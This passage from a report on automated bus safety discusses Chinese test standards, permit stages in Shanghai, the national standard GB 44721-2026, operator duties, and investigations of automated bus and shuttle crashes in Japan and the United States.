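The pedestrian tests are also easier than the hidden-pedestrian scenario, in which the automated bus has only 1.8 seconds to respond to the child behind the stopped bus. In the tests, the dummy starts to cross at 5 to 6.5 km/h when the vehicle is 3.5 to 4.5 seconds away. At 40 km/h, even 3.5 seconds is 39 metres, so a bus that detects the dummy at once can stop by braking at less than 2 m/s². The tests are a reasonable check of whether the bus responds to someone in plain view.

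The standard's moving target vehicles are passenger cars, which are usually low enough for a sensor on a bus roof to detect an adult behind them. Beijing's drafters also used only cars in their version because cars are more common and larger vehicles could not meet the required accuracy in speed and timing. Neither reason rules out hiding a dummy behind a parked bus, because the bus doesn't have to move.

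The biggest omission concerns standing passengers. Feng and colleagues list no braking limit among the overall pass conditions, so a bus could pass by braking at 8 m/s² with sandbags on board. Testers already have to record acceleration at least 50 times a second, accurate to 0.1 m/s². An operator can therefore ask for the braking record of each run and reject a bus that passed only by braking much harder than necessary.

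### Three passes and 72 hours

北京市经济和信息化局's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明* explains the choice of three runs. One run is not enough because some vehicles behave differently each time they meet the same scenario, and more than three would raise the cost. A system that fails one run in ten still has a 73 per cent chance of passing all three. If a bus does three runs at each of its two loads, the chance of passing all six falls to 53 per cent.

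Beijing's draft for cars allows one retest after a failure, in which the car must again pass all three runs. For a test item with a single scenario, the retest raises the chance of passing from 73 to 93 per cent. Testers should still report the failed first attempt, because it may be the best evidence of an intermittent fault.

GB/T 44719, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), requires road tests to include at least 72 hours of automated driving in total. If the system can operate in light below 50 lux, roughly the level of a dimly lit street, the tests must include night driving. The vehicle must not be responsible for a crash, break traffic rules or drive in a way that makes the test operator intervene. Changing the destination does not count as an intervention. The vehicle also must not wait too long, disrupt other traffic or brake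 hard without reason.

The ban on needless hard braking is especially useful for buses, but a 72-hour test gives little chance to observe such braking. At about 10 km/h, the average speed of Shenzhen's B888, a bus would cover 720 kilometres in that time, or some 66 round trips. If it braked hard for no reason once every 5,000 kilometres on average, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of completing the test without doing so. That rate is 120 times the limit used in the London study.

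Counting interventions as failures also gives an operator employed by the supplier a reason to delay taking over, because an early takeover may fail a bus that would have stopped by itself. Testers can reduce this pressure by letting the operator intervene freely, then replaying the moment in simulation to see what the bus would have done. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists an amendment to GB/T 44719 that is open for comment, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027.

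### Beijing's standard and ISO 21734

Beijing's draft track standard has no part for buses. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation lists two parts, one for passenger cars and one for driverless delivery vehicles. The drafters left the bus-platform tests out of the part for cars to reduce the burden on companies. One of the new tests requires the vehicle to stay out of a bus lane, so a bus that correctly used the lane would fail.

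Some of its other additions would suit a bus better than the national tests do. Two dummies cross side by side instead of one, and the three runs must include an adult and a child. An electric two-wheeler pulls out from the kerb, accelerates to 20 km/h and moves in front of the vehicle within three seconds. The optional tests for driverless operation disable a camera, radar, lidar, the electronic controls or the power supply at 30 and 60 km/h, with an obstacle ahead. Beijing could turn these into a third part for buses by adding platforms, a larger vehicle to hide pedestrians and limits on braking.

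ISO 21734 is an international standard for testing the performance of connectivity and safety functions in automated buses used for public transport. Part 2 will set performance requirements and a test procedure. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment on 13 February 2026 (*BS ISO 21734-2 Intelligent transport systems*, 2026). Until there is a final version, a supplier that says its bus meets ISO 21734-2 should specify which draft it means and provide the test results. Buyers should check whether the tests include standing passengers, doors and departures from stops, which matter more on a bus than on other automated vehicles.

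### Testing again after a change

A software update can fix one scenario and break another, so engineers should compare the old and new versions run by run, not just by total failures. Suppose the old version fails 40 of the 9,216 simulated runs and the new one fails 30. If the old version passed 12 of those 30, the update has introduced 12 failures, perhaps all involving children in the rain, even though the total fell. Engineers should explain every new failure before the update reaches a bus with passengers.

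The number of tests to repeat depends on what has changed. After new brake settings, testers need to repeat the braking tests on a track at both loads, because simulation may not reproduce the hardware accurately enough. After correcting the kerb at one stop on the map, they may need to retest only that stop and the approach to it. A new perception model or a retrained end-to-end model can affect every scenario, so testers need to run all the simulated scenarios, a selection of track tests and supervised trips along the route.

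A single test bus may not represent the fleet, since a camera can be slightly misaligned on just one vehicle. For fleets of more than five cars, Beijing's draft requires testers to check that the vehicles have the same sensors and then test 20 per cent of the fleet. Testers applying this rule to the ten larger buses in Guangzhou would test two.

A new route can make earlier test results irrelevant even when the software stays the same. Suppose the automated bus used to pass stopped buses at a distance of 1.5 metres, but a street on the new route leaves only 0.6 metres. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a stopped bus at 5 km/h would then enter the automated bus's path after 0.4 seconds instead of 1.1. Testers have to check whether their earlier runs included a gap that narrow. If not, they need new simulations and track runs, or a lower speed past that stop. They also have to check their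 earlier runs when an operator extends a daytime service into the evening, moves a stop or diverts buses around roadworks.

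## Approval: from the safety case to a passenger route

After a bus passes its tests in China, it still needs permission to carry passengers, and no single authority can grant every approval. The city decides whether to allow a trial on its streets, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves the model as a product, and local transport officials license the service. The city's permission is enough to start carrying passengers. Shenzhen's B998, for example, opened under a demonstration permit.

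### From a Shanghai test track to a paying passenger

Suppose a software company and a bus operator want to run a Level 4 bus, with a safety officer on board, on a ten-kilometre round-trip route in Shanghai. The city's basic rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), provide for road testing, demonstration, trial operation (示范运营) and commercial operation. A demonstration carries volunteers, while a trial operation can serve the public and charge fares.

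The measures that took effect on 30 October 2026 govern the procedure. The 2022 rules, *上海市智能网联汽车示范运营实施细则*, set the conditions for trial operation until the end of 2027. The table combines the two, but the applicant's paperwork listed for the early steps comes from the consultation draft of the measures.

| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | Who may be on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | Third-party test body | A pass in each test that applies to the bus | Test staff |
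| Road test | City working group; police issue temporary plates | Track results, operating conditions, test plan, risk analysis, insurance | Trained testers |
| Demonstration | City working group; police issue temporary plates | Road-test report, assessment of the bus's abilities, plan for recruiting volunteers | Volunteers |
| Trial operation | City transport commission, after an expert review | 15,000 km of automated driving, ten supervised passenger trips | The public |
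| Commercial operation | Industry ministry for the vehicle, city for the service | Product approval, registration, transport permits | The public |

The city's industry commission leads the working group, which also includes the city's transport commission and police. The main document is a safety self-declaration, supported by reports, in which the applicant states that the bus can run safely on a named route for a set period. Experts review the application, and the working group then confirms the declaration.

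Under the draft, the track tests had to include objects that the system could detect but not identify, such as a mattress in the lane. The bus also had to detect emergency vehicles or recognise a police officer directing traffic, and at least request human help when it encountered one. Testers could not use public roads to test braking performance, so evidence about hard braking had to come from the track.

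Before volunteers could board, a technical body had to assess the road tests using data the bus had sent to the city's platform. The assessment had to cover which situations the bus encountered, how safely it handled roads of different risk levels and how reliably the system worked. If a Level 4 system used artificial intelligence, the applicant also needed an assessment of the risks this created.

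The draft gave no minimum distance for this step. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) proposes 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the intended route, after at least 200 kilometres on a track. At 10 km/h, the average speed of Shenzhen's B888, a bus covers 1,000 kilometres in 100 hours, so a bus that slow could qualify in less than half of the 240 hours.

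Shanghai's conditions for trial operation are more demanding. An applicant's buses must together drive at least 15,000 kilometres in automated mode, with at least 3,000 kilometres each, and cover every road on the declared route. An applicant may start with no more than five buses, which would meet both distance requirements by driving 3,000 kilometres each. On the ten-kilometre route at 10 km/h, this would take each bus 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour days. The buses could do all their driving in April and May, and so satisfy the rule without being tested in winter fog.

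Robotaxis need 200,000 kilometres in total and 5,000 per car. The lower figure for buses, 15,000 kilometres, is reasonable for establishing familiarity with the road, because it amounts to 1,500 round trips on this route, whereas a robotaxi has to cover a whole district. It is harder to justify in terms of risk, because a bus carries more people and some of them may be standing.

The buses must also complete at least ten passenger trips that a third party chooses at random and supervises. A bus cannot pass if it has a takeover, a traffic violation or a crash for which it is responsible. Random selection stops the supplier from choosing trips at quiet times. But ten trips is a small sample, and a bus that needs a takeover on one trip in 20 still has a 60 per cent chance of completing all ten without one.

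The transport commission then has a third party examine the proposal and calls a meeting of experts. The applicant revises its operating plan in response, and the commission issues a notice that allows transport officials to license the buses. Later the applicant may add up to 30 buses at a time, so a fleet could grow from five to 35 in one step. A more cautious authority would review how the first five had performed before approving such an increase.

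Shanghai has allowed automated buses into trial operation, according to the Shanghai Intelligent Connected Vehicle Testing and Demonstration Working Group's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025年度）* (2026). These services may charge passengers, so a fare does not show that a bus has national product approval.

### Keeping the permit

A permit covers a particular version of the bus on a particular route. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that during trial operation, the company must get the working group's approval before it installs any software update. In the two earlier stages, a small update needs only a filing if it adds no driving function and leaves the operating conditions unchanged.

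Requiring approval before software updates are installed prevents untested changes from reaching passengers, but it also delays repairs. If engineers find that the software misreads a new set of traffic lights, the operator may have to drive that junction manually until the review is complete. An authority can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance which tests a small correction needs.

Demonstration and trial operators report to the working group every quarter. After certain serious events, including any that injure or kill someone, they must stop at once, report the event within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. The consultation draft listed injuries separately from crashes, so an injury to a passenger who fell when the bus braked would probably count, even if the bus hit nothing.

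Insurance is also a condition of approval. Shanghai's draft required cover for people on board, through either seat insurance or personal accident insurance. A policy that pays only per seat is a poor choice for a bus with standing room. Jiangmen asks for at least 2 million yuan of cover per seat or per person for paid pilots, and per-person cover is the better choice for its operators.

### Product approval and GB 44721-2026

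Before a bus can move from trial to commercial operation in Shanghai, its model must be in the industry ministry's product catalogue. The operator also needs ordinary registration for each vehicle, a transport licence and vehicle permits. As an alternative to the national catalogue, Shenzhen can register Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from its own catalogue for use within the city, but they may not serve as school buses with the automated system on.

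National approval of automated vehicles has run as a pilot programme since 2023. The four ministries in charge published a guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, that begins with requirements for the manufacturer. The company needs a dedicated development organisation, specialists in everything from system design to whole-vehicle testing, and full-time teams for functional safety, safety of the intended functionality, cybersecurity and software updates. It must also keep a database of who made the perception, decision and control systems and how they perform, so a bus maker that buys its driving software from another firm still has to know how that software performs.

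The first two models to gain conditional approval, in December 2025, were Level 3 cars. From 1 July 2027, manufacturers seeking approval for a new Level 3 or Level 4 model will have to meet GB 44721-2026, the first mandatory national standard for such systems. TechNode reported that the ministry has published the final text, which also covers remote assistance. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles, including buses, according to *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), a notice from USITO, an American technology trade body.

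Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) gives the industry ministry's account of the standard, which describes three kinds of inspection. These could be used, for example, to check a manufacturer's claim that its bus passes a stopped bus slowly enough to avoid hitting anyone who steps out from behind it.

Inspectors first examine the manufacturer's safety management, which must cover safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and improvement from design until after the vehicle enters service. If an operator reports that a pedestrian nearly walked into the side of a bus, inspectors should be able to trace the report to an engineer, a revised list of hazards and a new test. Without such a process, a company may repeat its mistakes in the next model, even if its test results are excellent.

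In the second inspection, reviewers check whether the safety file, the standard's version of a safety case, is complete and robust. A complete file would cover stopped buses in rain, at night and on narrow streets. A robust file would still support the claim if an assumption were slightly wrong, for instance if pedestrians emerged at 6 km/h instead of 5.

A third-party test body then runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. These tests check a sample of the manufacturer's evidence and cannot replace it, so the standard also requires the manufacturer to run all three kinds of test itself during development.

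The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver and must not expose its users or other people to unreasonable risk. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, because that average includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. For a bus, the natural comparison is with an attentive bus driver, who protects standing passengers as well as people on the road.

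The ministry's account includes no separate requirements for standing passengers, doors or bus stops. A manufacturer must still cover all three in its safety file to satisfy the general rule on unreasonable risk, but a reviewer who usually deals with cars may not notice if one is missing. The transport authority should give the reviewer a list of bus hazards before the inspection starts.

Models that already have approval will probably get longer to comply. SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported that the February draft gave them until the thirteenth month after the start date, or roughly the middle of 2028.

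### What applies until July 2027

For now, manufacturers can follow an earlier, recommended version of the standard. It covers the driving task, what happens when the system cannot continue, and communication with people, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). Three mandatory standards already apply to parts of the system. One covers data recording. The other two cover cybersecurity and software updates, and apply to models that manufacturers have submitted for approval since July 2026.

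Some voluntary standards cover buses directly. Shanghai's DB31/T 1593-2025 sets technical requirements for automated bus services and has been in effect since September 2025, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *《智能网联汽车网络安全保障能力测评要求》等15项地方标准的公告* (2025). In the neighbouring province, the Jiangsu Automobile Industry Association's *General technical requirements for autonomous driving micro-cycle bus* (2024) covers small automated buses. An authority can make either standard binding by writing it into a permit or contract.

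Automated buses must also meet the rules for ordinary buses. A new mandatory standard on bus construction takes effect on the same day as GB 44721-2026, according to Code of China's *GB 13094-2025 Safety requirements for bus construction* (2025). SESEC reported that a planned revision of the standard for low-floor city buses would add emergency door controls for passengers and emergency windows beside wheelchair spaces. Both would help on a bus whose officer is busy or absent. The revision would also require a partition around the driver's compartment, and regulators will have to decide how to apply this to buses without a driver's compartment.

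### The operator's duties

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's 2023 guidelines add duties for the company that runs the service. Buses without product approval are exempt, but the duties are a useful minimum for them too. The route must pass a traffic safety assessment and stay on enclosed or simple roads. "Simple" is open to interpretation, but B888's route across the old centre of Luohu would be hard to call simple.

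Before service begins, the operator must write a safety plan that states the bus's operating conditions, staffing, risks, control measures and emergency procedures. It must also sign agreements that set out its responsibilities and those of the manufacturer, the safety officers and others. Professionals review the plan and assess the risks, and the operator sends the results to the local transport, traffic police and emergency authorities.

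This plan should connect the bus's general abilities to the actual street, which the manufacturer's safety file cannot do. The file might show that the bus can stop for a pedestrian whom it detects at 20 metres. The plan has to identify the stop where a hedge hides people until they are 12 metres away, and set a lower speed there. An operator that copies the manufacturer's list of risks may miss the hedge.

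The bus must send key data to the operator and the local authorities in real time, and keep data from at least the last 90 seconds before a crash or a failure of the automated system. At 30 km/h, 90 seconds covers 750 metres, usually enough to include the previous stop. The required data include position, speed, acceleration, control mode, what the system perceived, remote commands, faults and video of the surroundings.

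These requirements have gaps for injuries on board. The interior video has to show the driver's condition and how the driver interacts with the system, but the guidelines do not require a view of the whole passenger area. A passenger can also fall without a crash or a system failure, so the fall might not trigger the recorder. An operator should have the bus save its data after every hard stop and whenever the officer presses a button.

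The guidelines set no sampling rate, though it matters as much as the length of the recording. Xiamen's draft would accept one transmission per second. In that second, a bus at 40 km/h moves 11 metres, and its brakes can reach full force and release again. The record may therefore show that the bus stopped but not that it jerked. To detect a jerk, the operator needs many readings a second, as testers already collect on a track.

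If a serious hazard arises and the operator cannot guarantee safety, it must promptly suspend the service. The guidelines give no thresholds for this, so the safety plan should set them, for example two unexplained hard stops at the same place in a week. The decision to suspend is easier on mixed routes like Guangzhou's, where conventional buses can keep running.

The operator must also hold emergency drills, tell passengers how to get out and report technical defects to the authorities. It would be valuable to share these reports with every city that uses the same software, because a defect found in Guangzhou may also be present in a bus in Shenzhen. Under the guidelines, reports go up through local and provincial authorities, but operators do not have to warn one another. A national standard for exchanging data about safety events is being drafted.

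Rules written with cars in mind can fail on a bus. Xiamen's draft, for example, would require the driver to ensure that passengers wear seat belts during trial operation. Applied literally, that would prohibit standing, though the draft covers commercial vehicles and does not explicitly ban it.

### What the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would change

China's national traffic law does not yet have a chapter on automated vehicles. A State Council bill to revise the law had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and was open for public comment from 28 August to 26 September. Nine of the bill's 170 articles deal with automated driving. If passed, they would allow approved vehicles on the road outside local trials.

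To win product approval, a model would have to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules at a qualified institution. Once registered, an automated vehicle could use its system anywhere within its operating conditions. The manufacturer would have to make it impossible to switch the system on elsewhere, and nobody could modify the driving functions without authorisation. If a bus's operating conditions excluded heavy rain, for example, the bus would have to prevent the officer from switching the system on in heavy rain, not just display a warning.

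The draft law's biggest change is to who is held responsible for a traffic violation. If an automated bus in Tongxiang runs a red light while the system is driving, police currently take action against the vehicle's owner or manager under the regulations of Jiaxing, the city that administers Tongxiang. Under the draft law, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the automated system played no part in the violation.

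This gives the company that can correct the behaviour a reason to do so. But the draft names the vehicle's manufacturer, and on a bus another company may have written the driving software. The bus maker would then need a contract that lets it recover its losses and, more usefully, get the software corrected promptly. The operator would still be responsible for its own failures, such as sending out a bus with a dirty sensor.

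Police could obtain vehicle data after a crash, and the manufacturer would have to cooperate. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court on 7 September 2026 already lets courts order manufacturers, operators and others who control the data to hand over complete records when these are needed to establish the cause. It also confirms that victims can claim against the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

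The draft would require manufacturers to train vehicle owners, describe the operating conditions truthfully and provide clear instructions for emergencies. A supplier that advertised an all-weather bus could breach these requirements if its documents excluded heavy rain. Since the draft can still change, an operator signing a contract now should write these duties into it.

### The UN rules and Singapore's pilot

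GB 44721-2026 resembles new international rules because many of the same people shaped both. China led the drafting of the United Nations' global technical regulation on automated driving systems, GTR No. 26, which was approved in June 2026. Countries put a global technical regulation into effect through their own laws, while under its companion, UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's approvals.

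China's industry ministry says its standard covers all the core technical requirements of GTR No. 26. The standard adds a uniform set of test scenarios and more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, user information and training. Fixed scenarios make results easier to compare between suppliers, but engineers can tune a system to pass them. Test bodies can reduce this risk by varying speeds and distances without telling the manufacturer beforehand.

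The UN rules are still changing. Under a November 2026 draft of the accompanying non-binding guidance, a system may combine sensor data with other information, such as maps, and still count as driving in real time. This suits buses, which rely heavily on a stored map of their route. China and six other parties have proposed at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. The Chinese standard may therefore need revision within two years of taking effect.

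No international standard can establish that a bus is ready for a particular city. Xinhua reported that Singapore's Land Transport Authority has bought six automated buses and awarded a pilot to BYD, MOGOX and their local partner. The authority works in stages, much as Shanghai does, and an automated vehicle must pass a closed-circuit assessment before it can go onto public roads with a safety operator.

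MOGOX says it has adapted the buses to Singapore's climate and traffic rules and trained their systems on local road data. Traffic there keeps to the left, so the doors, the kerb and most cyclists are on the opposite side from those in China. A successful docking test at a Chinese kerb is weak evidence that the bus's left-hand sensors can do the same job, so testers have to repeat the docking, turning and blind-spot tests.

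Singapore's authority also owns the buses, which gives it an advantage that most Chinese regulators lack. As the buyer, it can specify in the contract what evidence it wants and refuse to put a bus into service until the supplier provides it. But having paid for the buses, it may be reluctant to admit that they are not good enough. Singapore also needs the pilot to succeed, since 70 per cent of its 9,900 bus drivers are over 40 and 60 per cent come from abroad. The staff who assess the buses should therefore not be responsible for filling the drivers' rosters.

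### Whether a manufacturer can vouch for its own bus

GB 44721-2026 relies on a safety file that the manufacturer writes about a product it wants to sell. The manufacturer decides which hazards to list and which tests to present, and it knows far more about the system than any reviewer. The main danger is omissions, which are harder to find than false claims because a test may expose a false claim. A reviewer may check 200 well-supported claims about pedestrians and cars without noticing that none covers a passenger walking to a seat.

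The city may not be impartial either. Shanghai's industry commission leads the working group that reviews applications, and the city's 2021 rules also make the commission responsible for planning the industry's growth. Its officials may want a local company to succeed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The reply is that only the manufacturer and its suppliers know enough to write the file, including what data trained the perception software and which computers share a power cable. An authority that wrote the safety case itself would have to get nearly all its facts from them, and would then find it hard to criticise its own work. On this view, independence has to come from the people who check the file. The new standard provides for outside inspectors and test bodies, and Shanghai adds randomly chosen trips and a live data feed that does not depend on the manufacturer's summary.

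This is a good argument for who writes the file, but it does not show that the checking is sufficient. Ten supervised trips and a set of track tests can reveal common problems, but they can't confirm that two computers will almost never fail together. That claim rests on the manufacturer's own calculations. The transport ministry's guidelines provide an even weaker check, because the operator arranges the review of its own safety plan. Shanghai's approach is better because its transport commission appoints the third party that examines a proposed trial operation.

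An independent reviewer should consider the route and its passengers and list what could go wrong before opening the manufacturer's file. The differences between this list and the manufacturer's will be the most useful part of the review. The reviewer also needs access to raw records and failed tests, because a file of successes alone cannot show how close the bus came to failing.

The authority should keep checking the safety file against operating data once passengers are on board. If the file predicts one needless hard stop every 100,000 kilometres and the city's data show one every 5,000, the authority has evidence that part of the safety argument is wrong, even if it doesn't understand the software. Tianjin has proposed a similar check for operators that want to move from demonstration to a commercial pilot. Third parties would assess how often people had to make critical interventions,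 how much of the driving was automated and how many crashes occurred.

A small city may not employ anyone who can read such a file. It can hire outside engineers or share them with other cities that use the same bus, as long as the authority chooses them and they can recommend refusal without losing their fee.

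## Crashes and passenger injuries in service

Crash investigations add to a safety file's list of possible failures by showing what has gone wrong, including combinations of errors that a reviewer might not think of. The table lists 11 events involving automated buses and shuttles in Japan, North America and Europe. These events don't show how often automated buses crash in China, but at least eight of the vehicles had someone on board to supervise or drive, as Chinese ones do. A dash means the named sources give no figure.

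| Place and date | Speed | Who was driving | What happened | People hurt | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, November 2017 | Stationary | System, attendant on board | Lorry reversed into it | 0 | Official finding |
| Vienna, July 2019 | Up to 12 km/h | System, supervisor on board | Contact with a pedestrian | 1 | Disputed |
| Columbus, February 2020 | 11 km/h | System | Sudden stop | 1 | Unknown a week later |
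| Tokyo, August 2021 | About 6 km/h | System and driver together | Hit a pedestrian | 1 | Official finding, partly unresolved |
| Whitby, December 2021 | — | Attendant | Hit a tree | 1 | Unknown three weeks later |
| Eiheiji, October 2023 | 4 km/h | System, at Level 4 | Hit a parked bicycle | 0 | Official finding |
| Hachioji, August 2025 | 20 km/h | System, driver supervising | Swerved into a tree | 3 | Official finding |
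| Komatsu, May 2026 | — | System, driver supervising | Touched a kerb | 0 | Official finding, by elimination |
| Yahiko, 2026 | — | A person, after a switch to manual | Hit two pedestrians | 2 | Possible human error |
| Gothenburg, 2026 | — | Probably the system | Tram ran into its back | 0 | Reason for braking unknown |
| Washington, 2026 | — | System, driver supervising | Car ran into its back | 0 | Operator's account only |

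### Steering failures in Hachioji and Komatsu

On 29 August 2025, a small bus carrying 12 seated passengers and three staff was driving itself at about 20 km/h along a national road in Hachioji, western Tokyo, when it suddenly swerved left. It hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h, damaging its windscreen and slightly injuring three people. The bus was running at Level 2, at which the system steers and controls speed but the driver must watch the road.

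Tokyo's metropolitan government (2025), in *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故*, traced the swerve to a design flaw. The control software normally read a new target position every 0.1 seconds. On this trip it read a target that had been in its memory for 22 seconds and tried to steer back to it. Investigators reproduced the error in simulation and found that the flaw had existed since the software was developed. This model of bus already had Level 4 approval.

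The software did have a limit on sudden steering, to prevent skids and rollovers, but it did not apply at such a low speed. The system was therefore free to turn the front wheels about 25 degrees to the left. If a bus has its axles L metres apart and its front wheels turned through an angle δ, its rear axle follows a circle with a radius of

R = L / tan δ

With four metres between the axles, the radius of the curve is 8.6 metres. At 20 km/h, a bus on that curve moves two metres sideways in just over a second, so a supervising driver has almost no time to correct it.

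The software then planned a path without allowing for the angle of the wheels. The planned path missed the tree, so the system did not brake, but the bus could not follow that path. The bus also had no independent collision avoidance. A separate emergency brake would have helped only if it had checked the course set by the wheels rather than the planned path.

The planned changes address each of these weaknesses. The software will timestamp control data so that it can reject old data. The vehicle will block steering commands above a set angle or speed of rotation, and engineers will add an independent collision-avoidance system. Fault tests should also include old values and values that are plausible but wrong. Shanghai's 2023 tests disabled parts of a moving vehicle, but cutting off the data would not have reproduced the Hachioji error, because the software still had data and treated it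 as current.

On 13 May 2026, an automated bus from the airport in Komatsu, Japan, turned too wide in the roundabout outside the city's main station and scraped its left front corner on the kerb. The bus had no passengers, and the driver was unhurt. The software had given a suitable steering command, but the wheels did not follow it. Komatsu's city government (2026) reports in *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* that investigators found no defect in the automated driving system or the manual steering equipment. They concluded that the fault lay in the steering equipment that only the automated mode uses.

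This conclusion is reasonable but rests on ruling out other causes. Investigators tried to reproduce the failure at the depot in May and in the roundabout in June, and the bus steered correctly each time. The operator replaced the whole automated steering unit. Engineers also added a monitor that compares the commanded steering angle with the actual one and stops the bus if they differ too much, and a second function that prevents the bus from leaving its planned line. Automated service resumed on 4 August, 83 days after the crash.

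A bus needs both the monitor added at Komatsu and limits on steering commands, as at Hachioji. The monitor would not have prevented the Hachioji crash, because the wheels there did what the software ordered, and the limits would not have helped at Komatsu.

### Objects that the system missed or misjudged

Japan's first crash during Level 4 automated driving happened in the town of Eiheiji on 29 October 2023. A vehicle carrying four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h, then detected the impact and made an emergency stop. No passengers were hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the town attributed the crash to a failure to recognise the bicycle visually and planned to improve recognition. At 4 km/h, a bus that takes half a second to react and brakes at only 1 m/s² needs about 1.2 metres to stop. Braking was therefore not the limiting factor, and driving even more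 slowly would have done little to address the recognition failure.

A person can also misunderstand what the system is checking for. Japan's transport ministry describes an example in *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, a set of cases it reconstructed from real incidents in government-funded trials. The bus's software treated objects as collision risks only within an area that engineers had set around its path. On one stretch, the shape of the road put part of the bus outside that area. The system detected an oncoming vehicle but did not predict a collision, so the driver assumed there was room and drove on, and the two vehicles' mirrors touched.

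In another of the ministry's cases, staff had programmed the wrong path to a bus stop and had not checked it on the road before a preparatory run. When the bus came too close to the kerb, the operator pressed the ordinary stop button instead of the emergency one, so the bus slowed too gently and scraped the kerb. Checking the path first would have been better protection because it would not have depended on the operator choosing the right button at the last moment.

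### Falls without a crash

On 20 February 2020, the Columbus shuttle mentioned earlier stopped suddenly while travelling at 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h). A woman slid from her seat to the floor and needed medical attention. Muir (2020), in *EasyMile suspends tests following passenger injury*, reported that the city's project team stopped running both of its shuttles. Five days after the fall, the US road safety regulator suspended passenger service on every EasyMile shuttle in the country until it had evaluated their safety.

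The shuttle stopped for no visible reason, according to an extract from a Forbes report in the AI Incident Database. EasyMile said it was running tests to study how suddenly the shuttle stopped. Neither account gives a final cause or the deceleration. Low speed alone did not protect the passenger, because any stop from 11.4 km/h in less than about two metres requires a deceleration of more than 2.45 m/s², the level at which people began to slide off forward-facing seats in the research described earlier.

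A bus can also injure passengers by speeding up. In one of the ministry's cases, a bus climbing a hill slowed behind a parked vehicle. The driver took over the steering to go round it but left the accelerator under automatic control. Once the way ahead was clear, the software increased the power, the gearbox changed down because of the slope, and the bus surged forward. A passenger on a sideways-facing seat near the front fell and was injured.

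The fault lay in how the driver and the software shared control, since the driver had acted sensibly and the software had responded correctly to a clear road. On a bus with this design, turning the wheel should at least prevent the system from accelerating until the driver gives confirmation. The ministry also advises developers to learn how the original bus behaves from its drivers, because the gear change was a feature of the vehicle.

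### The athlete in the Paralympic village

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette bus and a visually impaired judo competitor collided at a crossing in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. He suffered a minor injury to his left leg. In *自動運転車事故調査報告書*, Japan's Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Committee (2023) reconstructed the collision from the bus's log and cameras. The bus was running at Level 2, with five passengers, a driver and an attendant on board.

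| Seconds before the bus stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15 | Bus begins to slow because of another person near the crossing |
| 9.1 | Driver presses "GO" just before the bus comes to a complete stop |
| 5 | Driver looks towards the athlete |
| 4 | Bus enters the crossing, and the athlete turns towards it |
| 2.2 | Driver presses "SLOW DOWN" |
| 1.6 | Bus begins to slow |
| 1.3 | System detects the athlete within 50 cm and applies the normal brake |
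| 1.0 | System detects him within 30 cm and applies the emergency brake |
| 0.9 after stopping | Driver presses the emergency-stop button |

In automated mode, the driver could start, slow or stop the bus but could not steer or accelerate. Once the driver pressed "GO", the software stopped taking account of people on the pavement beside the crossing and no longer braked for them, because the traffic guards who stood at the crossings would otherwise have kept the bus waiting indefinitely. The driver then became responsible for predicting whether anyone would step out.

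The software could still brake for someone very close to the bus's side, but the athlete was walking at about 1.2 m/s and would cover 50 centimetres in about 0.4 seconds. The engineers had designed this function for objects that the bus might scrape as it passed, not for a person walking towards it.

The "SLOW DOWN" button was slow to take effect because the software reduced power gradually to protect passengers. The bus's speed rose from 6.1 to 6.3 km/h before falling. The committee found that once the athlete changed direction, the driver could have predicted that he would cross. Allowing for a normal reaction time, the driver pressed the button about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late.

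Investigators could not interview the driver. They thought he might have expected a traffic guard, who was holding out an arm to stop pedestrians, to keep the athlete from crossing. Martelaro and colleagues' explanation, that the driver assumed the athlete could see the bus, is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

The guard was following his training. The organisers' manual gave the buses priority, and the security company took this to mean priority over pedestrians. The organisers and Toyota had meant priority over other vehicles, with pedestrians coming first. The guard had noticed the athlete but did not call out, and could not tell how well the athlete could see. Toyota had earlier asked for traffic lights at every crossing and believed this junction needed six people to direct traffic, but the organisers provided two. The committee added that Toyota's 2019 description of the bus as equivalent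 to Level 4 may have misled the people working around it.

The police took a narrower view, referring the driver to prosecutors for negligence and finding no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure, according to Jiji Press (2022) in *選手村事故、書類送検*. The driver admitted the charge. The police's view is compatible with the committee's finding, since a driver can be negligent in a badly arranged system. But prosecuting him would not change the guards' instructions or the 50-centimetre braking zone.

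In an early statement, Toyota also said incorrectly that the operator had activated the emergency brake before the bus stopped (Insurance Journal, 2021). The log shows that he had pressed "SLOW DOWN", and that he pressed the emergency button only after the bus had stopped.

It is still unresolved whether he would have prevented the collision by pressing the emergency button instead. Toyota did not give the committee the braking delay and jerk figures it needed, saying that they varied with the road and the vehicle. The emergency button had also cut all power before the automated system could save its detailed sensor data. The recorder needs its own power supply so that it can still save this data after an emergency stop.

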